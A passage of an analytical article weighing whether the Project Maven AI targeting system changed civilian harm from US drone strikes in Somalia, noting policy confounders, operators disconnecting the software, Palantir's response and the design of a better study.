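Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rule that strikes there required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role is almost impossible to isolate because the Pentagon rarely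 discloses which strikes used it.

Maven's role in Somalia is also in some doubt. The operators who disconnected the software were among its first users there, and if it stayed disconnected for long, many of the "after" strikes happened without it. Shabibi notes that developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, but that training could not have affected the strikes if nobody was using the models' output.

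Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but did not address the Somali figures. The article contains no response from the Pentagon. The figures don't show that Maven protected or killed anyone. The comparison is most useful as evidence against the claim that introducing AI made strikes safer for civilians, since harm per strike did not visibly fall.

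A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in the same months. It would need the military's record of which strikes the software supported, including those where staff rejected its marks. It would also need independent casualty reports for both groups, because the attackers' own assessments could miss the same victims that the targeting process missed.
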